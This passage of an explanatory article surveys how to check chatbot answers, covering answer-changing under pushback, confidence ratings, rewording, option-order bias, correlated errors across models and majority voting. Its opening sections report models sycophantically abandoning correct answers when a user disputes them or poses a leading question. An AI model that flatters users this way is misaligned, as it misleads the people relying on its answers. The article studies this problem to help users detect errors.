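| Asks it to answer again, and to change only if sure it was wrong | 0 | 5 | 57.0% |
| "I think that's wrong" | 12 | 71 | 30.0% |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 | 21.5% |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 | 83.0% |

Asking again had almost no effect, and saying the answer was wrong mostly turned right answers into wrong ones. Only a follow-up that contained the correct answer fixed many mistakes, and a user who already knows the answer doesn't need the chatbot. The ten losses in the last row are probably mostly scoring errors.

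A chatbot's agreement with a leading question such as "Wasn't it 1995?" can be very weak evidence that the answer is right. Gupta and colleagues found that naming the user's favoured answer in the challenge made three small models end up with that answer more often, by 14 to 50 percentage points depending on the model and the type of question. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that, on factual questions, models were most easily swayed when the user presented an opinion as shared with the model, as in "we think".

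SycEval, a test on maths and medical questions, found a sycophancy rate of about 58%, and *PARROT* (2025) reports that most of this consisted of changes from wrong answers to right ones. But SycEval's stronger challenges, as Gupta and colleagues describe them, named an answer, which was the correct one when the model had started out wrong. These changes therefore show that a model can accept a correction from someone who knows the answer, but not how it responds to a user who only has a doubt.

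Telling the model not to give in is unlikely to solve the problem. When Lee instructed Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, neither the rescue rate nor the regression rate changed measurably, though this test used only short replies. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) tested six models with questions that took a view for granted and found that an explicit instruction to avoid sycophancy could make them more sycophantic.

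When Lee instead altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity so that it never gave up a right answer, the model also mostly stopped correcting its wrong ones. The rescue rate fell from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy stayed the same.

### Asking for something to check

A user can ask a chatbot how confident it is, but the number it gives is hard to use as a check on its answer. Kumaran (2026) found that a model's stated confidence reflects how ready it is to commit to an answer more than whether the answer is right (*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*).

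Saadat and Nemzer also asked their models to rate their confidence from 1 to 100. They added the rating when the answer was right, subtracted it when it was wrong, and averaged the results. Gemini 3 Pro had the best score, +69.0, which they take as a sign of good calibration. But a model with Gemini's accuracy that gave a rating of 100 every time would also have scored +69.0, so the score doesn't show that Gemini's ratings were higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

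A follow-up is more useful when it produces something the user can check without relying on the chatbot's judgment of its own answer. In the bike-trip problem, where PaLM left out the last 15 miles, a user could ask for the distance of each stop from the start. The reply would either place the second stop at mile 45 or reveal the mistake, and the user wouldn't have to suggest an answer or imply that anything is wrong. For a legal question, the user could ask which clause the answer relies on, then read it.

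If the chatbot changes its answer, the user should look for a reason that can be checked, such as a corrected sum or a newly quoted rule. If it only apologizes and gives a different number, the new answer is no better than another guess.

Detailed reasoning can also make a model more likely to stick to a wrong answer. Huang and Zhang replaced some of Sonnet 4.6's earlier answers with step-by-step derivations. Correct derivations made the model less likely to abandon a right answer under pressure, although this effect was unclear in a second set of problems. Derivations with one false step made it less likely to give up a wrong answer when the user disputed it. The steps are useful because the user can check them, so a long explanation deserves no extra trust unless someone has done so.

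Sources help most when they contain the answer. Tran took questions that four small models had got wrong twice and added one sentence from a relevant document. If the sentence contained the right answer, the models corrected between 67% and 76% of the errors. If it didn't, they corrected at most 12%, and such sentences also made the models change up to 70% of answers that had been right. A user who asks for a source should read the passage before pasting it into the chat. If the passage settles the question, the user doesn't need to ask the chatbot again.

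A follow-up can also uncover a condition that the first answer missed. A user who has asked about a tax deduction can ask which facts the answer depends on. If the reply mentions being self-employed and the user has an employer, the first answer may not apply to them. They can then ask the full question again in a new chat, stating that they have an employer.

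## Rewording the question or asking another chatbot

A second answer is a better check if it isn't affected by whatever caused the mistake in the first. If an odd phrase in the question misled the chatbot, rewording the question may avoid the problem. If the chatbot learned something false in training, it will probably repeat the mistake however the user words the question, and another company's model may be more likely to get it right. Neither change is certain to help, because the new wording may not remove the cause of the mistake and the other model may have learned the same falsehood.

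### How much the wording matters

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on questions reworded to keep their meaning. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the new versions, and automatic checks removed any that seemed to ask something else. The models answered at temperature zero, so most of the changes should come from the wording and not from random sampling. The results for GPT-4.1 were:

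| Test | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, average over wordings | Accuracy, most common result | Questions with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 38.4% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 75.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 93.6% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 90.9% | 7.7% |

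On SimpleQA, rewording changed the result for almost 30% of the questions, for example from right to wrong or from wrong to no answer. Average accuracy hardly changed because the gains and losses cancelled out. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones, and reasoning at length also helped, but neither eliminated the problem.

Some of the changes probably come from faulty rewordings. People checked about 1,250 rewordings and agreed that 92% to 98% of them, depending on the test, were still the same question. On GSM8K, all 13 models scored 3 to 6 percentage points lower on the average wording than on the original. Such a uniform drop could mean that some rewordings lost information, or that the models had seen the original problems in training.

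This affects whether voting across several wordings seems worthwhile. The most common answer was more than one point less accurate than the answer to the original wording in 27 of the 52 combinations of model and test, and more than one point more accurate in only five. But GPT-4.1's most common answer was 0.4 to 3.9 points more accurate than its average over all wordings on each of the four tests. The second comparison is more relevant to someone asking their own question, because there is no published wording the model could have learned.

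Faghih and colleagues also had models reword SimpleQA questions before answering them, and report that this improved six of seven models. In several cases, it mainly made the model attempt more questions. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, so the share of its attempted answers that were right fell from 19% to 15%. GPT-4.1 did improve slightly, from 39.4% to 41.8% right, with almost no change in wrong answers.

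### Rewording compared with repeating

Because the models answered at temperature zero, these results don't show whether rewording works better than simply asking again. The financial study by Zhang and colleagues allows a rough comparison. They altered exam and accounting questions in ten ways, such as rewording, translating, reordering the options or adding irrelevant text, and usually made three new versions of each kind. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave consistent but wrong answers this often:

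| What changed | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions for reasoning | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| The wording of the question | 6.4% | 5.3% |
| The language | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Irrelevant text added | 7.8% | 9.7% |

Rewording the question left at least as many consistent errors as repeating it with different instructions for reasoning. Translating it left slightly fewer, but small differences between the rows mean little because not every kind of change suited every question. These results give no sign that rewording exposes mistakes better than repeating the question does.

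Answers counted as consistent if they had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1, and 60% of all the wrong answers met that threshold. The score compared the original answer with the three new ones. On the multiple-choice questions, a single different answer lowered the score to about 0.59, so all four had to agree to reach 0.8. An answer that stayed the same when someone reworded the question three times would have been in this group.

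Rewording is more likely to help when the user can see what may have gone wrong. For example, in the forest question that Yazan and colleagues used, asking for a sovereign state would rule out French Guiana. This changes the question as well as the wording, which is often what the user needs. The new version should not contain the answer the user suspects, because a chatbot is more likely to agree with a leading question.

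### When the order of the options decides

People often ask a chatbot to choose from a list, and the order of the list can affect its choice. Ding tested this with 48 GPQA questions, giving each to GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini with the options in their original order and in two random orders. The models answered 50 times for each order.

When the options were reordered, the most common answer stayed the same for only 56% of the questions with GPT-4.1 and 35% with the mini model. It should have stayed the same for all of them if the models' choices depended only on the options' content. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, regardless of its content, although D was correct for a quarter of the questions in the original order.

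Some of the agreement between repeated answers to multiple-choice questions therefore came from a tendency to pick the option in a certain position. Regenerating an answer keeps the options in the same order, so this tendency can make the answers match. Shuffling the options, or asking the question without them, removes that cause of agreement.

Accuracy also fell after shuffling, from 50% to 29% for the mini model and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. This is harder to explain, because random shuffling should help about as often as it hurts. The test had only 48 questions, so the fall could be partly due to chance. Newer models may give steadier answers.

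### Different models, similar mistakes

Asking another company's chatbot is a bigger change than rewording the question, but companies train their models on much of the same public text and often in similar ways. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option. On one set of questions, with 71 models, the two wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

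Pairs of more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The results on the first set imply that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would share about 74% of their wrong choices. Being from the same company added only about 2 percentage points. Kim and colleagues also describe 2025 work by Goel and colleagues, which used a measure that adjusts for accuracy and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. As with reasoning, this may be partly because the remaining mistakes are on harder questions.

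Chatbots with different names may also share the same model. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the GPQA questions. For each pair, Ding estimated how often their wrong answers would match by chance, allowing for each model's tendency to pick certain answer letters.

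| Claude model | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The result for Opus could be chance, and all three samples are small. Still, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer as each Claude model on 22 to 29 of the 46 questions, and between a fifth and just under half of those shared answers were wrong. All four models missed the same six questions. On one of these, they all chose D but the answer key gave B, so the key may be wrong.

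Zhang and colleagues found a similar overlap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Both were wrong in 282 of 4,264 comparisons, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were unrelated. They conclude that combining models does not detect these shared failures. A second model could still have caught many of the other errors. The figure of 45 implies that each model was wrong about 440 times, so one model was right in roughly a third of the cases the other got wrong.

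A second model may also be most useful for mistakes that repetition can't reveal. Tan and colleagues found such mistakes in Qwen2.5-14B, and the larger Llama model seldom shared them. Their definition of a shared mistake was stricter, since the second model also had to repeat the error. Many of the questions also had no fixed options. The overlap between models depends on the kind of question, so no single figure will apply to everything a user asks.

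### How many votes several models are worth

If models tend to fail on the same questions, five of them provide less evidence than five independent voters would. Statisticians describe this with the correlation ρ, which here measures how closely one model's being right goes with another's. It is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if the models are always right and wrong together. The effective number of independent votes from n models is

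n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from how much the share of correct votes varies between questions. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives that correlation multiplies the variance of that share by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, which is the same as having fewer independent votes. Five models with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent votes. The effective number can't rise above 1/ρ however many models the user adds, a limit that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also derives.

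*Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of AI trading signals, gives a formula for the accuracy of a majority of three correlated votes. If each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p(p + ρ(1 − p))(3 − 2p + ρ(2p − 1)) / (1 + ρ).

For models that are each right 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers, this gives:

| Correlation (ρ) | Three models are worth | Five models are worth | Very many are worth | Accuracy of a majority of three |
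|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 votes | 5 votes | No limit | 78.4% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 73.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2 | 71.4% |
| 0.75 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.3 | 70.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70% |

At ρ = 0.5, most of the 8.4-point gain from three independent votes disappears. These accuracies assume that difficulty varies between questions according to a beta distribution, and other distributions with the same correlation can give different results. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) considers voters who all copy one shared answer some of the time and otherwise answer independently. If they copy half the time and each is right 70% of the time, ρ is also 0.5, but a majority vote among very many of them would be right 85% of the time. So the effective number of votes can warn of duplicated evidence, but it can't predict accuracy by itself.

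ρ can also overstate how often models make the same mistakes if researchers calculate it from the models' answers rather than their errors. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.52 between five models' answers, which makes the models worth about 1.6 votes. But that correlation includes agreement on correct answers. Five perfect models would have a correlation of 1 without sharing any mistakes.

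In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two similar tests, the majority did worse than the best single model, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

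People also disagree on some of those questions, so a model that sides with a reasonable minority counts as wrong. And 2.2 votes is still more than one model would have provided by answering nine times. The models ran at temperature zero, so those nine answers would have been almost identical and together worth little more than one vote.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without web access on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Questions that only one or two models missed may have raised this figure, because when only one model is wrong, there is no other wrong answer to differ from it.

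A vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues take as a sign that the group "knows" the answer but a vote can't recover it. This is much weaker evidence than it looks, because if 15 people each picked one of four options at random, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

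They also conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows to use Gemini 3.1 Pro for Colombian law. But the 15 models averaged about 74.6%, so the vote was almost 10 points better than choosing one at random. It beat 11 of the 15 but had no advantage over the other three strong models, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2, which scored between 85.6% and 86.9%.

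### Asking a second model or using the better one

A group of chatbots can do worse than its best member even when they don't share mistakes. Suppose one chatbot is right 90% of the time on questions with two possible answers, two others are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority of the three is right 86.8% of the time, because the two weaker chatbots sometimes outvote the better one. Always following the best chatbot would therefore be more accurate than the vote, but someone who didn't know which one was best and picked at random would be right only 76.7% of the time, about 10 points less than the vote.

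*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) compared these choices on 150 competition maths problems with three open models. The starting model answered each problem 16 times, and its most common answer was selected. A second model then answered eight times, and if at least five of those answers agreed on a different result, that result replaced the first model's. On its own, R1-8B was right 69.6% of the time, gpt-oss-20b 81.3% and Qwen3-30B 84.2%.

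| Starting model | Second model | Change from starting model (points) | Change from the better model alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | gpt-oss-20b | +7.1 | −4.7 |
| R1-8B | Qwen3-30B | +14.0 | −0.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B | +4.7 | +1.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | R1-8B | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | R1-8B | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | gpt-oss-20b | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A better second model corrected many of the weaker one's mistakes, but no pair was clearly more accurate than its better model alone. The 1.8-point gain could easily be due to chance. When the starting model was R1-8B, a vote on just the second model's eight answers did slightly better than the combination, which also used R1-8B's 16. The study covers only maths and three fairly small models, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from combining two strong models with different strengths.

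Changing how a model works on the problem also helped. When the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 answers only 43% of the time, so choosing more carefully from them could not have fixed most of the errors. Eight more answers from the same model added 0.7 points on average under the five-of-eight rule, while having the model write programs to calculate the answer and running them added 2.2 points. Under a stricter rule requiring six matching results, the programs added 2.6 points and never replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

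### When a second model helps

Most users have no test scores showing which chatbot is best at their kind of question. The best chatbot for maths may not be the best for employment law, and its maker may have updated it since the last published comparison. Asking a second or third chatbot therefore protects users who picked a poor one. But if they ask only two and the answers conflict, a vote can't settle it.

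Agreement is still informative when models share many mistakes. In Kohli's main test, all nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. On the others, the majority was right only about 63% of the time. If the models had been independent, their unanimous answers would almost never have been wrong, rather than wrong about 9% of the time. But the difference in accuracy would still help someone decide which answers to look up first.

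A user can also ask a second model only when the first gives inconsistent answers. Saluru (2026), in *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering*, asked Gemini 3.1 Pro the same multiple-choice questions about short videos three times. If all three answers matched, Saluru kept that answer. Otherwise, Saluru used Claude Opus 4.8's answer. This sent 207 of 1,001 questions to Claude and raised accuracy to 68.4%, from 67.0% for the best Gemini run. On a separate test, accuracy rose from 80.2% to 82.0%.

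The improvement was 14 questions on the larger test and three on the smaller one, so it is modest and uncertain. Saluru's main comparison also leaves out Claude answering every question, which might have done as well or better. Gemini processed the whole video while Claude saw 24 still images, which may have made their mistakes less alike. But the benefit depended heavily on the number of images, since accuracy on the smaller test fell to 78.4% when Claude saw 48.

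A user who switches models only after the first gives conflicting answers will also miss errors that it repeats confidently. To catch some of those, the user has to ask a second chatbot even when the first seems sure. This makes most sense when a mistake would have serious consequences and there is no easy source to check. It may not help much, though. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, using other AI sources had no clear association with accuracy when the chatbot's first answer was wrong.

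When the models disagree, examining their reasoning may help more than taking another vote. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds the step where several solutions first differ and has a model judge only that step. On four sets of maths and knowledge questions, the system was about 3.2 points more accurate than a majority vote, averaged over four ways of organising the models. A model that judged the complete solutions did no better than a majority vote.

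The system used small models, and the researchers had trained its judge on problems with known answers, so a chat user shouldn't expect the same gain. But the method is easy to copy by hand. If two chatbots disagreed about the bike-trip problem, the user could find the first line where their solutions differ, probably the position of the second stop, and check that line against the question. This would settle the conflict without the user having to know which chatbot is better.
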